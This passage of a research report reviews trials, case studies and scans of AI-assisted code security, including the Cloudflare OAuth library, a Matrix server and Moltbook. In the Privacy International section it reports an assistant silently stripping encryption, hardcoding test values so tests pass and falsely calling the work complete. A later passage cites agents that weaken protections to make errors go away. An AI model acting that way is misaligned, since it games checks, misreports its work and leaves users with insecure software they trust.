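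They could not do the same for the clinic's access rules. Only the clinic can say whether a nurse may read every patient's file, and its staff don't need to know programming to do so. But they have to realise that they need to tell the assistant, and then somebody has to check that the program enforces the rule.

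## What programmers produce with an assistant, and whether they can judge it

The programmer who asks an assistant for code is usually responsible for checking it. The benchmarks described so far do not test this, because a model answers a fixed request and researchers grade the answer. In practice, a programmer decides what to ask for, edits the code, runs it and judges when it is good enough, and each step can remove or add flaws. Researchers measure the combined effect with controlled trials in which some people write a program with an assistant and others write the same program without one.

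Five trials published between 2022 and 2026 compared the security of code written with and without an AI assistant. One found that the assistant made the code less secure, and the other four found little or no difference overall. The findings were more consistent on how well participants judged their own code. Many believed their insecure code was secure, whether or not they had used an assistant.

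### Three trials with early models

The first three trials used Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, or the version of GitHub's Copilot that ran on it. Both are long out of date, so these trials are now better evidence about people than about assistants.

Perry and colleagues gave Codex to 33 of their 47 participants, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone had up to two hours for a set of short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, and could search the web.

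The encryption task was to write two Python functions, one to encrypt text with a given key and one to decrypt it. Of the 33 people with Codex, 7 wrote a secure version, compared with 6 of the 14 without it. In the Codex group, 17 people used an unsafe method or library, in some cases a substitution cipher, which swaps each letter for another. In the other group, 2 people used an unsafe method or library. One participant received code that used EAX, a method of authenticated encryption. The code returned the ciphertext but not the tag needed to detect tampering, so the participant assumed the tag was unnecessary and handed in a program without that protection.

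The signing task used ECDSA, a common signature algorithm that normally needs a fresh secret random number for every signature. If those numbers are predictable, an outsider may be able to work out the signing key. One of 33 participants with Codex wrote a secure answer, compared with 3 of 14 without it. The usual fault was a library with a poor source of random numbers, and Codex often suggested libraries whose documentation includes a warning that they are insecure. But 12 of the Codex group's answers were blank, would not run or used a library the researchers could not identify. Among the answers they could judge, 1 of 21 with Codex and 3 of 12 without it were secure, and these samples are too small to prove much.

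Perry and colleagues concluded that people with a Codex assistant wrote significantly less secure code. Their regression, which adjusts for differences in experience and training, supports this less firmly. The p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the assistant had no effect, was 0.018 for encryption, but the researchers' correction for testing several tasks required 0.01. For all five tasks together it was 0.056, just above the customary limit of 0.05. The Codex group did worse on four of the five tasks, so the conclusion is probably right for that model, but it is less certain than its fame suggests.

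Participants also rated the security of their answers. On every task, the average rating was higher in the Codex group.

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) studied 58 students who had two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C. Half of them used a smaller version of Codex. The task involved no cryptography. Three of the researchers read every program together, without knowing who had used the assistant, and recorded memory-handling flaws.

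The researchers tested whether the rate of severe flaws per line was less than 10% higher in the assisted group than in the unassisted group, a tolerance they chose themselves. The data supported this for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but just missed the usual significance threshold for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06). The measured rate was lower with the assistant, by up to 22%. Later papers sometimes misreport the 10% tolerance as a finding of 10% more security bugs with an assistant. People typed 63% of the flaws in the assisted group's code and 60% of the lines, so Codex's suggestions were about as flawed as the code around them.

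In the third trial, by Asare and colleagues, Copilot seemed to help only with the harder of two problems. Most of the 25 participants were graduate students. The easier problem was to write a sign-in function, and the harder one was to write code that processed a file of financial transactions. On the harder problem, the median security score was 54 out of 100 with Copilot and 42 without. But only 18 people produced a working solution, and if Copilot had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur about a third of the time (p = 0.36). The trial is therefore weak evidence that Copilot helps with hard problems, although people often cite it for that.

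### Professionals and Java's security libraries

None of these trials tested many professionals, and only Perry and colleagues tested cryptography. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) did both in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. They hired 44 professional developers with at least a year of Java experience through a freelancing site. Each developer did one task with Copilot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and another without AI. The researchers varied the order and which task came with Copilot, so 22 people did each task in each condition. They recorded everyone's screen and excluded five other people for breaking the rules, for example by apparently using AI when it wasn't allowed.

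In the first task, the developers wrote the part of a program that opens a secure connection to a server. In the second, they added Google's OAuth sign-in to a desktop program that counts the unread messages in a user's Gmail account. The researchers told all the developers that they would judge the code on both function and security.

| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| **Secure connection** | | |
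| Working programs | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Average time | 26 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Outdated or unspecified protocol version | 19 | 18 |
| Accepts any certificate | 2 | 1 |
| No hostname check | 22 | 22 |
| Developer rated the program insecure | 3 | 1 |
| **OAuth sign-in** | | |
| Working programs | 10 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Average time | 62 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Fully secure programs | 0 | 0 |
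| Developer rated the program insecure | 5 | 2 |

Copilot helped people finish the harder task, even after the researchers allowed for differences in experience (p = 0.007). It made no comparable difference to security. None of the OAuth programs they analysed used the state parameter or PKCE, which protect the exchange between the application and the sign-in service, and all of them stored the application's secret in the code or in an unencrypted file. The only security fault that occurred without Copilot but not with it was sending sign-in data over an unencrypted connection, which two people did.

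The library's design had a far larger effect than the assistant on whether the developers' code checked a server's identity. Java checks the server's certificate by default, and 41 of the 44 developers did not replace that check. It checks the hostname only if the programmer requests it, and nobody did.

Counting only fully secure programs is a strict measure, especially for the OAuth task. A desktop application stores its secret on every user's computer, where it is hard to protect, so even a specialist might have struggled to meet every requirement on the list. The missing hostname checks are harder to excuse, because a proper solution to the first task included one.

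With 22 people in each condition, the trial could reliably detect only large effects, such as the rise from 10 to 20 working programs. Without help, 19 people used the outdated protocol. The assistant would have had to reduce that number to about 11 for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With the assistant, 18 people used it, a result compatible with anything from an improvement of about 26 percentage points to a deterioration of about 17.

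The absence of secure programs is similarly limited as evidence. Even if one in ten people with Copilot could write a fully secure program, a group of 22 would contain none about 10% of the time. The hostname result is firmer because it covers all 44 developers. If even 7% of such developers routinely added the check, a group of 44 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time.

The developers rarely asked Copilot about security. Seven mentioned it in their requests, but five of those had copied the words from the task description. One of the other two finished the sign-in program and then asked Copilot to review it for security problems. Copilot's recommendations included encrypting stored credentials, but the developer ended the task without changing anything. The second developer told Copilot to act as a security expert and still received code that accepted any certificate,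 with a note to replace that part before real use. When this developer asked Copilot to check the code again, Copilot restored the certificate check.

### A larger trial of login code

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) had enough participants to detect a smaller effect. The researchers recruited 159 developers from the freelancing site Upwork and divided them equally into groups using no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, or the paid version. Everyone wrote a small Python website where users register, log in and keep a list of links, and was told to pay attention to security. The researchers checked the 138 working programs for five kinds of flaw and gave each program one point for every kind it avoided.

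| Share of working programs with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Average score out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |

The average score was higher with Gemini, but the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The improvement in password storage looks more solid. In the two Gemini groups combined, 19% of people stored passwords insecurely, compared with 40% of those without AI. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. This was the largest gap among five comparisons, so it deserves some caution, but it is still the best evidence from any of the trials that an assistant helps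 people with one of the protective duties.

Almost all the programs in all three groups were vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, an attack in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend. The contrast with passwords may come from what a program needs in order to run. A registration page has to store the password somehow, so the programmer or the assistant must choose a method, and Gemini evidently tended to choose a good one. A website runs without protection against forged requests, so nothing prompts anyone to add it.

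The groups may not have been quite comparable. Jost and colleagues dropped 30 people for using the wrong tools, and 23 of those came from the Gemini groups, including some who had not used Gemini at all. If confident programmers were more likely to ignore Gemini, the remaining Gemini users were slightly less skilled than the original Gemini groups, and the comparison understates Gemini's benefit.

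### Why the trials disagree

The trials differ so much that their results do not really contradict one another. The most important differences are in the task, the model, how well people did without help, and how researchers scored the code.

| Trial | Assistant | Task | Unaided result | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Codex | Five short tasks, two of them cryptographic | 43% secure on encryption | Share of secure answers |
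| Sandoval and colleagues | Smaller Codex | Shopping list in C | 2.14 severe flaws per working function | Mainly flaws per line |
| Asare and colleagues | Early Copilot | Sign-in and transactions in C | Median scores of 82 and 42 out of 100 | Share of listed flaws avoided |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Copilot on GPT-4o | Secure connection and OAuth in Java | None fully secure | Presence of each misuse |
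| Jost and colleagues | Gemini, free or paid | Login website in Python | 1.81 out of 5 | Five flaws, one point each |

The difference in security varied by task even within a single trial. Perry and colleagues found the clearest differences in Python and JavaScript, but on their one C task, people with and without the assistant wrote about equally secure code. Sandoval and colleagues and Asare and colleagues used only C and also found no significant difference. Most of the recorded flaws in C were small memory-handling mistakes, which both people and Codex made frequently. In encryption tasks, one bad choice of library or method makes the whole answer insecure, and that choice often came from Codex.

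A study can show that an assistant makes code less secure only if some people write secure code without it. In the study by Perry and colleagues, six of the 14 unaided participants encrypted the text securely, so that number could have fallen with an assistant. In another task, which involved restricting access to files, participants who answered securely either already knew the method or found it on the web. The researchers suspect that participants with Codex searched less. In the trial by Mousavi and colleagues, no unaided developer wrote fully secure code, so Copilot could not have lowered the number who did.

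The model surely matters too. Newer models did better in the Java benchmarks, and a current one is unlikely to offer a substitution cipher to someone who asks for encryption. But nobody can tell from these trials how much of the change since 2022 comes from the models, because no two used the same tasks. Repeating Perry and colleagues' five tasks with a current assistant would be a cheap and direct way to find out.

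The choice of measure can reverse a result. In the trial by Sandoval and colleagues, the assisted group had fewer severe flaws per line of code but slightly more per working function (2.24 compared with 2.14). The assisted students wrote longer programs, averaging 281 lines compared with 248, and extra lines lower the number of flaws per line without making a function safer.

### More working programs, more insecure programs

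Most of the trials compare flaw rates, but the harm from insecure code depends on how much of it people use. That amount is the product of three things:

*insecure programs in use = programs attempted × share that work × share of working programs that are insecure*

In the OAuth task, the 22 people without Copilot produced 10 working programs, and the 22 people with it produced 20. All 30 programs were insecure. A programmer would probably have abandoned or postponed a program that did not work, while one that signs users in successfully is ready to go online. If an assistant doubles the number of working programs, it must also halve the share that are insecure to keep the number of insecure working programs from rising.

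The shopping-list trial has the same pattern in a milder form. Students with Codex wrote 124 functions that passed the basic tests, and those functions contained 278 severe flaws. The other group wrote 84 such functions, with 180 severe flaws. The Codex group's total was 54% higher, although its rate per function was only 5% higher. For the totals to be equal, the Codex group's rate would have had to be about a third lower than the other group's, at 1.45 severe flaws per function.

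Assistants also affect how many programs people attempt. Everyone finished the secure connection, but it took 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without. A developer who spent the saved time on similar work could produce nearly twice as many connections without a hostname check. Some people, including people who do not program, will attempt programs they would never have started alone.

The argument depends on the assistant producing more working code, which it did not do in every trial. People with Codex wrote correct encryption less often than people without it (67% compared with 79%). In the trial by Jost and colleagues, 47 of the 53 people without AI finished a working website, compared with 41 using free Gemini and 50 using the paid version. Even in the shopping-list trial, the difference in working code was not statistically significant. The best support comes from one hard task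 with one assistant. But models have since become much better at writing working code, so assistants probably do help more often now.

The two-hour limit may also exaggerate the effect. Some of the 12 people who failed the OAuth task without the assistant would have finished it with more time, and their programs would presumably have had the same flaws. If so, the assistant helped people finish insecure programs sooner but added fewer of them than the trial suggests.

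The effect on security also depends on what people would have done without the assistant. If the clinic's programmer could not have written any encryption alone, the notes might have stayed in plain text, and poor encryption would not be much worse than that. An OAuth program without PKCE still saves its users from typing their Google password into an unfamiliar application. But if the clinic would otherwise have bought an established product or hired a specialist, using the assistant has made its patients less safe.

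An unchanged flaw rate can therefore reassure someone choosing between two finished programs but worry a company that lets every team use an assistant. The company has to consider the total number of flaws, because it does not gain security reviewers as it produces more code. If it produces twice as many programs and reviews the same number as before, a larger share will go unreviewed, even though the assistant is no worse than the people it helps.

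### Do assistants cause the overconfidence?

People often combine two different claims, that assistants make programmers more confident in their code without good reason, and that programmers misjudge security code even without an assistant. If assistants do inflate confidence, a better-designed one might solve the problem. If only the second claim is true, removing the assistant would change little, and someone else would have to check the code either way.

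Perry and colleagues are the main source for the first claim. Participants who used Codex were more confident that their code was secure on all five tasks and did worse on four. Among those who wrote insecure encryption code, the average confidence rating was 3.5 with Codex and 2.0 without it. But the researchers classed the encryption code of only two people without Codex as insecure, so the 2.0 average apparently comes from two ratings.

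Asare and colleagues similarly found that participants with Copilot were more confident on the harder problem. Those participants' code also scored somewhat higher, so the extra confidence may have been justified. Across the whole trial, participants gave 58% of their solutions one of the top two security ratings.

The trial by Mousavi and colleagues is better suited to the question because every developer worked in both conditions. After each task, the developers said how far they agreed that they had solved it securely. The published percentages work out like this:

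| Developers who agreed or strongly agreed | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Secure connection | 17 of 22 | 14 of 22 |
| OAuth sign-in | 14 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Both tasks | 31 of 44 | 31 of 44 |

The researchers found that Copilot had no significant effect on how many people believed their code was secure. Over the two tasks, 3 people with Copilot called their code insecure, compared with 8 without it. This gap may be because 12 of the people who attempted the OAuth task without Copilot had no fully working program, which is a good reason to disagree with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely".

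Agreement with that statement is a loose measure, because a developer might have meant that the program was reasonably secure for a two-hour exercise, and the researchers' list was long. Still, 31 of the 44 developers agreed after the secure connection task, where every program lacked one of the two checks on the server's identity, which is a serious omission by any standard.

The second claim therefore has much better support than the first. Assistants may well have made people overconfident in 2022, when their code was often worse than what people wrote themselves, and a similar effect could return with agents whose work looks more polished. With the assistants tested since then, the clearer danger is that people's confidence has little to do with how secure the code is. As assistants improve, people will more often be right to feel confident, but they still won't know in which cases.

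### How professionals check suggestions

Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 developers, team leaders and security specialists for *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* between July 2023 and March 2024, and compared their answers with discussions on Reddit. Most interviewees doubted the security of AI-written code but used assistants anyway, often every day and sometimes for security work.

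They described checking suggestions in up to three stages. Almost all read the code, many then ran it and fixed what failed, and about half mentioned a colleague's review or further testing. Several said they checked AI-written code the same way as any other code. But when reading the code, most people looked for functional mistakes, and one did not check security at all. Running and testing the code can also miss security flaws. The clinic's encryption, for example, would pass both.

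Some of the developers considered short pieces of generated code safer. One said that a few generated lines raised no security concerns, and others thought that flaws would be easier to spot in a short piece of code. That may be true of many mistakes, but a security flaw can be a single line, such as a fixed nonce, or an omission, such as a missing hostname check.

Only a few interviewees reported running into a security problem caused by an assistant. Klemmer and colleagues also note that people may exaggerate how carefully they check. The small number of reports is only mildly reassuring, because people would not have reported flaws they did not recognise. One developer in the Gemini trial admitted not knowing enough about security to tell whether the code was insecure.

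Programmers appear less careful about security when observed at work than in interviews. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), 15 professionals talked about security in their daily work, and 14 of them then did a programming task with Gemini CLI, a coding agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks did not mention security but gave people a reason to think about it. Although all 14 had been discussing security a few minutes earlier, none included a security requirement in their first request, according to most of the paper. One passage says that 12 left it out, rather than all 14.

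Only two of the 14 developers found a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One, while writing a feature for users to edit their profiles, noticed that the agent's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could have changed another person's profile by sending a different identity. The other finished the task, asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and learned of a risk of overload attacks. The remaining 12 either did not look for security problems or were satisfied with code that still had some.

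This study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the agent made anyone less careful. The setting was also artificial: one participant was happy with the result for research purposes but would not have accepted it at work. It is still the closest available evidence on agents, because no controlled trial appears to have compared people using a coding agent with people working alone on security code. Such a trial would be valuable because an agent changes several files at once and gives its user more to read.

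Bappy and colleagues argue that assistants move security thinking from writing to review. A programmer who writes a login page by hand has to decide how to store passwords and may think about attackers while doing it, whereas one who receives a finished page has to remember to ask how it stores them. This is plausible, and some participants described it in themselves. One admitted to becoming lazy with AI tools and no longer reading every line. But most of the unaided developers in the Java trial also neglected security while writing, so the habit that assistants are supposed to displace may already have been weak.

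General experience is a weak predictor of who will catch a flaw. The developer who spotted the profile problem had only about two years of experience, while more senior participants missed security problems in their own tasks. In the trial by Jost and colleagues, more experienced programmers wrote somewhat more secure code, but experience explained only a small part of the differences in their scores. Participants who reported some background in security scored no higher than the rest (1.95 compared with 2.20 out of 5), though that background could be as little as one course, which might never have mentioned forged requests. Catching a flaw seems to depend on knowing the particular requirement and remembering it when it applies.

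Reminders can help developers who would recognise insecure code but don't think to check for it. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues, who altered ChatGPT's answers so that developers received insecure code. Many accepted it, including code that protected passwords with the outdated hash function MD5. Security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code, which suggests that some of the developers could recognise a bad answer once they thought to look. However, MD5 is unusually easy to catch, because its name appears in the code and a search for it turns up warnings. A developer who has never heard of PKCE could read the same reminder, check a sign-in program carefully and not notice that PKCE is missing.

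## Security code published by experts and by people who cannot read it

Nobody used the programs from those trials afterward. Published code has to protect real accounts, and strangers search it for flaws. Published AI-written security code ranges from a login library that specialists reviewed to a website whose founder wrote none of its code. Most of the evidence comes from single cases, so it is more useful for showing how protection fails than for estimating how often it does.

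### A login library with its prompts attached

Cloudflare's OAuth library handles the service's side of a sign-in, issuing the codes and tokens that let another application act on a user's behalf. Varda, the engineer who started it, published his prompts to Claude along with the code, so outsiders can see what he asked for and what he had to correct. At version 0.0.5, the library was being downloaded about 59,000 times a week, and Cloudflare still called it prerelease software.

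The prompts record two serious mistakes that Varda caught. The library encrypts some of the data it stores about each user, so that someone who copies the database cannot read it without a valid token. Claude first kept a spare copy of the encryption key in the same database. In another version, it encrypted the key with a hash of the token, but the library already used that hash as the token's ID and stored it next to the encrypted key. Either mistake would have let someone with a copy of the database read the data. Both versions encrypted and decrypted correctly, so they would have passed a round-trip test.

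When Varda pointed out the second mistake, Claude proposed 100,000 rounds of a slow key derivation function. This would have been safe but wasteful, because slow functions are meant to protect guessable passwords, and a token is a long random value. Varda asked for a different kind of fast hash that reveals nothing about the key, even to someone who knows the identification number. Claude kept getting one correction wrong, so a person wrote it by hand, according to a note in the project's history quoted by infinitebattery.

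### Two flaws that got through

In May 2025, Cloudflare disclosed two flaws that the reviewers had missed. It had already fixed both.

The first flaw was a missing check on the address users are sent back to. After a user approves an application, the service returns the browser to an address named in the application's request. Before doing so, it must confirm that the application registered this address, or the user's credentials may go to somebody else. The library checked the address only later, when the application exchanged its code for a token. According to OSV's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the missing check was much more important than the later one. An attacker could have impersonated a user, but only on sites that automatically re-approve applications the user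 has approved before, as many sites do.

The second flaw concerned PKCE, the one-time secret that protects the authorization code. The library included PKCE, but an attacker could make it skip the check, according to OSV's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025). PKCE is an additional defence, so bypassing it does not by itself give an attacker access to an account. It was optional in OAuth 2.0, but the draft of version 2.1, which the library implements, requires it.

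According to the OSV entry for the first disclosure, the library's author "knew what he was doing but flubbed it". He had thought about the address check a lot while designing the library, then forgot to make sure it was in the code.

This weakens the simple argument for experts, which is that knowing the requirement is enough. Cloudflare's engineers reportedly compared every line with the relevant standards, but a missing check has no line to compare. To find an omission, a reviewer has to take each requirement in turn and look for the code that meets it.

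### What outside experts made of it

Neil Madden, who has written a book on API security and worked on OAuth for years, briefly reviewed Cloudflare's OAuth library in June 2025. itsadok (2025) shared the review on Hacker News under the title *A look at Cloudflare's AI-coded OAuth library*, and Varda answered it there.

Madden found the code fairly well structured and liked the encryption design, which had come from the engineers. Claude also wrote the tests. Varda had been pleased with them, but Madden thought they were badly inadequate for a login service. He wanted at least one test for every requirement that the OAuth standards mark with MUST or MUST NOT, plus tests of deliberate abuse. Those tests would probably have caught the missing address check.

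They disagreed most sharply about how the library makes random tokens. It turned each random byte, a number from 0 to 255, into one of 62 characters by taking the remainder after division by 62. Since 256 is 4 × 62 + 8, eight characters come up 5 times in 256 and the other 54 come up 4 times. Madden called this a serious bug. He didn't think anyone could exploit it, and the small loss of unpredictability supports that view. An even choice gives log₂ 62, or about 5.954 bits of unpredictability per character, and the uneven one gives about 5.950.

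Madden took the bias as a sign that experts had not really reviewed every line. Varda replied that he had noticed it and left it because the tokens were secure anyway. Outsiders cannot tell whether a reviewer accepted a flaw or overlooked it unless the reviewer records the decision. Madden had also seen 21 changes on the project's first day with no trace of a review. Varda said a later clean-up had altered the dates, which accounts for the 21 changes but does not show who checked them.

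Another of Madden's findings reflects worse on the engineers' supervision of Claude. The engineers wanted to support applications that cannot keep a secret, such as those that run in a browser. Judging by the project's history, they asked Claude how to do this, and it suggested a sign-in method that OAuth 2.1 has dropped. The library did not need the method, because PKCE already covers such applications. Cloudflare disables it by default and warns that the standard discourages it, but Madden found that the setting to disable it took effect only in an optional part of the code. In this case Claude supplied the design as well as the code, and the reviewers seem to have been less confident in their own knowledge.

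Ory's founder also objected to two details of how the library stores secrets. The first is that the library stores a fast hash of each application's secret, when a slow hash would make guessing harder. This objection is weak because the library generates these secrets itself, and they are long and random. Ory explains in the documentation for its competing server that slow hashing is of little use for generated secrets, though the server uses a key derivation function by default.

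The second objection is that the library's source code contains a fixed "key", which anyone can read. Ory's founder argues that a person who obtained a user's token could therefore decrypt that user's stored data. That person would also need a copy of the database, and Cloudflare had promised only that the data would be unreadable without a valid token. Madden considered the fixed value fine because it works like a public salt and does not need to be secret. Ory is right that a secret value would have added another layer of protection. But a non-expert who had read that writing a key into source code is always a mistake could not have worked out which expert to believe.

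Madden thought the library written with Claude was probably no worse than if a person had written it, although he knew engineers who would have done better. His former employer, ForgeRock, found hundreds of security bugs in its own OAuth software, despite expert reviews and hundreds of thousands of automated tests. Varda conceded that he might have left fewer bugs if he had written every line by hand, but he would not have had time. A more junior engineer would have written the library for him to review, so a junior engineer's code is the fairer comparison.

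The work took Varda about five days, in between other duties, and he estimated that Claude made it two to five times faster. He warned against expecting the same speedup elsewhere. In remarks that Willison (2025) reproduced, he called the library a nearly ideal case, with a well-known standard and platform and a clear specification, and said that AI had saved him little time on the more complicated system that runs Cloudflare customers' programs.

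The clear specification also matters for automated checking. Every OAuth service must check the return address, so a machine could test for this without knowing anything about the application. The flaw in the experts' code was therefore one of the easier kinds to catch automatically. By mid-2026, stack.watch's *Workers Oauth Provider CloudFlare Workers Oauth Provider* listed no new flaws for that year. This is mildly reassuring, because the publicity had attracted far more reviewers than most libraries get.

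### An engineer outside familiar territory

In early 2026, Cloudflare's blog featured a second AI-assisted project, which turned out worse. Kuntz's *Building a serverless, post-quantum Matrix homeserver* described a server for Matrix, an open standard for exchanging encrypted messages across independently run servers. The Stack, which describes the project as vibe-coded, reports that its public page at first called it "production-grade" and that the code still contained "TODO" comments, which programmers usually use to mark unfinished work.

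The server lacked the features that let Matrix servers exchange messages safely. It also did not check permissions, such as who may remove a member from a conversation. Jade Ellis, a Matrix developer, told The Stack that Cloudflare's post contained overblown claims and information that was "just wrong". Cloudflare edited the post within hours to call the project a personal proof of concept, but InfoQ (2026) found that specific technical claims remained. InfoQ also reports that Matthew Hodgson of Matrix thought the code worked well as a demonstration and could become the basis of a real server.

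Cloudflare published both projects, and each implements a public standard, so the main difference seems to be how well the people involved knew that standard. Someone who has never built a Matrix server has no particular reason to ask where the permission checks are, and a model's confident summary will not prompt them to. The word "expert" is therefore too broad, because a capable programmer may not be an expert in the protocol being implemented.

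### A messenger that lost its encryption

The campaign group Privacy International describes its own experiment with AI coding tools in *Bad Vibes*. An experienced developer used the tools to build a Matrix server, a messaging program for it and a health app, while a novice used them to build a hiking trail review website.

The messaging program at first sent everything unencrypted. Matrix allows this, and many large public rooms work that way, but a private messenger should offer encryption. What followed took several rounds:

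1. The developer asked for encryption. The assistant invented its own scheme, so only people using the same program could read the messages.
2. Told to use the Matrix standard, it chose Olm, a library that had been out of date since 2024.
3. As the developer reported more problems, the assistant began removing the encryption without saying so. The program still looked as if it worked.
4. After much persuasion it started on Olm's replacement, but it never finished, and the program never sent a message encrypted in the standard way.

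The third step is the most worrying because the program may have seemed to improve. With the home-made scheme, someone using another Matrix program could not have read the messages, which even a beginner would notice. Without encryption, the messages would have arrived normally, so a user who judged by whether messages got through would have preferred the unprotected version. The experiment shows that the home-made scheme was incompatible and unreviewed, but Privacy International did not test whether anyone could break it.

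The server had a similar problem with its identity, the cryptographic key by which other servers recognise it. It created the same key at every start instead of creating a random key once and keeping it. Every copy of the server would have had that key, so other servers could not have told the copies apart. The mistake is easy to miss when testing a single server, because its identity stays the same after a restart, as it should.

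When asked to write tests, the assistant wrote the expected values into the code so that the tests would pass, and left the faulty parts of the server unrepaired. The tests in Cloudflare's library were incomplete but checked what the code really did, whereas these passed for functions that did not work. A person who can't read code must rely mostly on test results and the assistant's own account, and the assistant had called the server a "100% complete implementation".

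The health app was better. Registration and login worked, and administrators had a second login step. But the app stored passwords without a salt and let administrators see users' combined health data by default. The missing salt is a mistake in any program. A clinic might accept the administrators' access, but a support group might find it alarming.

The experiment covered four projects by two people, with no hand-written versions for comparison, and Privacy International campaigns on this kind of risk. The results can't be used to estimate how often an assistant removes encryption, but they show that it can happen during repairs, after the user has asked for encryption. The developer found the removal by reading the code.

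### What beginners can tell

According to Privacy International, the assistant gave the novice explanations that were either vague or full of jargon. It did not readily admit mistakes, even when asked directly, and it tended to agree with the novice instead of correcting them. The organisation also argues that the speed of the process keeps users from learning what the code does.

Privacy International describes the novice's experience but reports no security test of the finished website, so this part of the experiment doesn't show whether beginners produce worse code. It suggests only that one beginner could not find out whether the code was secure. Most participants in the trials described in the previous section misjudged their work, even though they could already program. People who cannot program are unlikely to be better at reading code, though they might be more willing to ask for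 help because they know they can't read it. A useful trial would give non-programmers a small task involving passwords and private records, let them question the assistant as much as they liked, and then compare their opinion of the result with an expert's.

Using code that one doesn't understand is sometimes reasonable. In the discussion that itsadok started, a programmer who is bad at mathematics described writing tests for the mathematical functions he needs in games, having a model write the functions, and accepting them if the tests pass. This works because he knows what the right answers look like and a wrong one affects only a game. He would not do it for anything essential. With security code, the user usually doesn't know the right answers, which include how the code should handle input that only an attacker would send.

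Another participant in the discussion repeatedly had to tell a model not to put passwords and other credentials in files that other people could read. He suspected it had learned this from online tutorials, which leave out security to concentrate on the basics. He knew enough to object each time, but a beginner who had learned from the same tutorials would think the model's version was normal.

### A website without access rules

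Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became the best-known failure of this sort in early 2026. Its AI authorship is unusually clear because its founder, Matt Schlicht, announced that he "didn't write one line of code" for it, according to SecurityBrief UK. His statement does not prove that he couldn't have read the code.

The security company Wiz found that outsiders could read and change almost everything in Moltbook's main database. Fortune (2026) reports that the exposed data included about 1.5 million credentials belonging to AI agents, tens of thousands of email addresses, and private messages. An intruder could have posted as any agent or rewritten its posts. Some users had put credentials for other services in their private messages, so the damage could have spread beyond the site. Moltbook secured the database after Wiz reported the problem.

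Moltbook used Supabase, a service that hosts databases and lets a web page query them directly. Each page carries a key that every visitor can see. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that this is how Supabase is meant to work and that the key is harmless as long as the database has its own rules about who may see which rows. For the clinic's patient records, such rules could be quite short:

```sql
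alter table records enable row level security;

create policy "patients read their own records" on records
  for select using (auth.uid() = patient_id);
```

The first statement blocks visitors from the table unless a policy grants them access. The second lets patients read rows that contain their own identification number. Moltbook had no such protection.

The ownership condition missing from the clinic's Python code is also missing here, from the database. The consequence is larger because the faulty `get_record` at least required a login. The flaw is also harder to see, since someone searching Moltbook's pages for carelessness would find an exposed key, which was harmless, and could miss the absence of rules in the database behind them.

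If an assistant writes only the first of the two statements, patients see no records, and somebody complains on the first day. If it writes neither, every page works and nothing shows that the protection is missing. With a safe default, leaving out both would also hide the records, which even a non-expert can notice. But the non-expert would then ask the assistant to make the error go away, and Deng and colleagues found that agents sometimes do that by weakening a protection.

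Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, told Fortune that the company had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications. Wiz sells security for such systems, so it has a reason to publicise the problem. His remark is consistent with Deng and colleagues' survey of agent-written websites, which is better evidence because the websites were not selected for having failed.

### Counting flaws in published code

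Famous cases are weak evidence of how common such flaws are, so researchers have also scanned published code in bulk. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, cites a survey by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 GitHub files that they attributed to AI tools. Python had the highest rate of flaws for every major tool. The researchers detected at least one weakness in 12.1% of files, but Surikov doesn't make clear whether that percentage covers all the files or only the Python ones.

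Either way, 12.1% is far below the rates from laboratory tests. In Surikov's own experiment, four Claude models wrote Python programs for 26 requests, and two static analysers raised at least one warning about 46% to 69% of the first drafts, depending on the model. Surikov took the requests from a benchmark built around common weaknesses, so every program could plausibly contain one. Many files on GitHub only lay out a page or define settings and perform no security function. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that people clean up AI-written code before publishing it, and it does not measure how often security code is flawed.

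Attribution is a weak point in any such survey because an AI-written file normally looks like any other. Researchers depend on some trace, such as a comment or a note attached to the change, and people who accept an assistant's suggestions as they type may leave none. Those who do leave one could be more conscientious than average, or they could be beginners who never thought to remove it, which would distort the rate in the opposite direction. Moltbook would be easy to classify only because its founder boasted about using AI to write it.

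Code can be correctly labelled as AI-written and still include choices made by people. Claude wrote most of Cloudflare's library, but Madden saw from the project's history that engineers had chosen one of the settings he criticised, which let other websites contact the service. Varda defended it as deliberate and safe. A scanner that flagged this setting would have counted it against AI. The omitted address check is even harder to assign to either AI or people, as a count must, because Claude did not write the check, Varda forgot to make sure it was there, and the reviewers did not notice it was missing.

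Lists of published vulnerabilities mostly cover software that other people install, because those people need to know when to update. The two flaws in Cloudflare's library therefore have entries, while the operator of a website can fix a flaw without creating one. Such lists will tend to under-represent the work of non-experts, who are more likely to put up a website than to publish a library. Entries also depend on how much review the code receives. Varda remarked that this library had received a hundred times more review than anything else he had written, and a less famous library with the same flaws might have no entries. Severity scores also differ between lists. OSV's entries give Cloudflare's two flaws 6.0 and 5.3 out of 10, while stack.watch shows an average of 7.95, probably from a different version of the scoring system.

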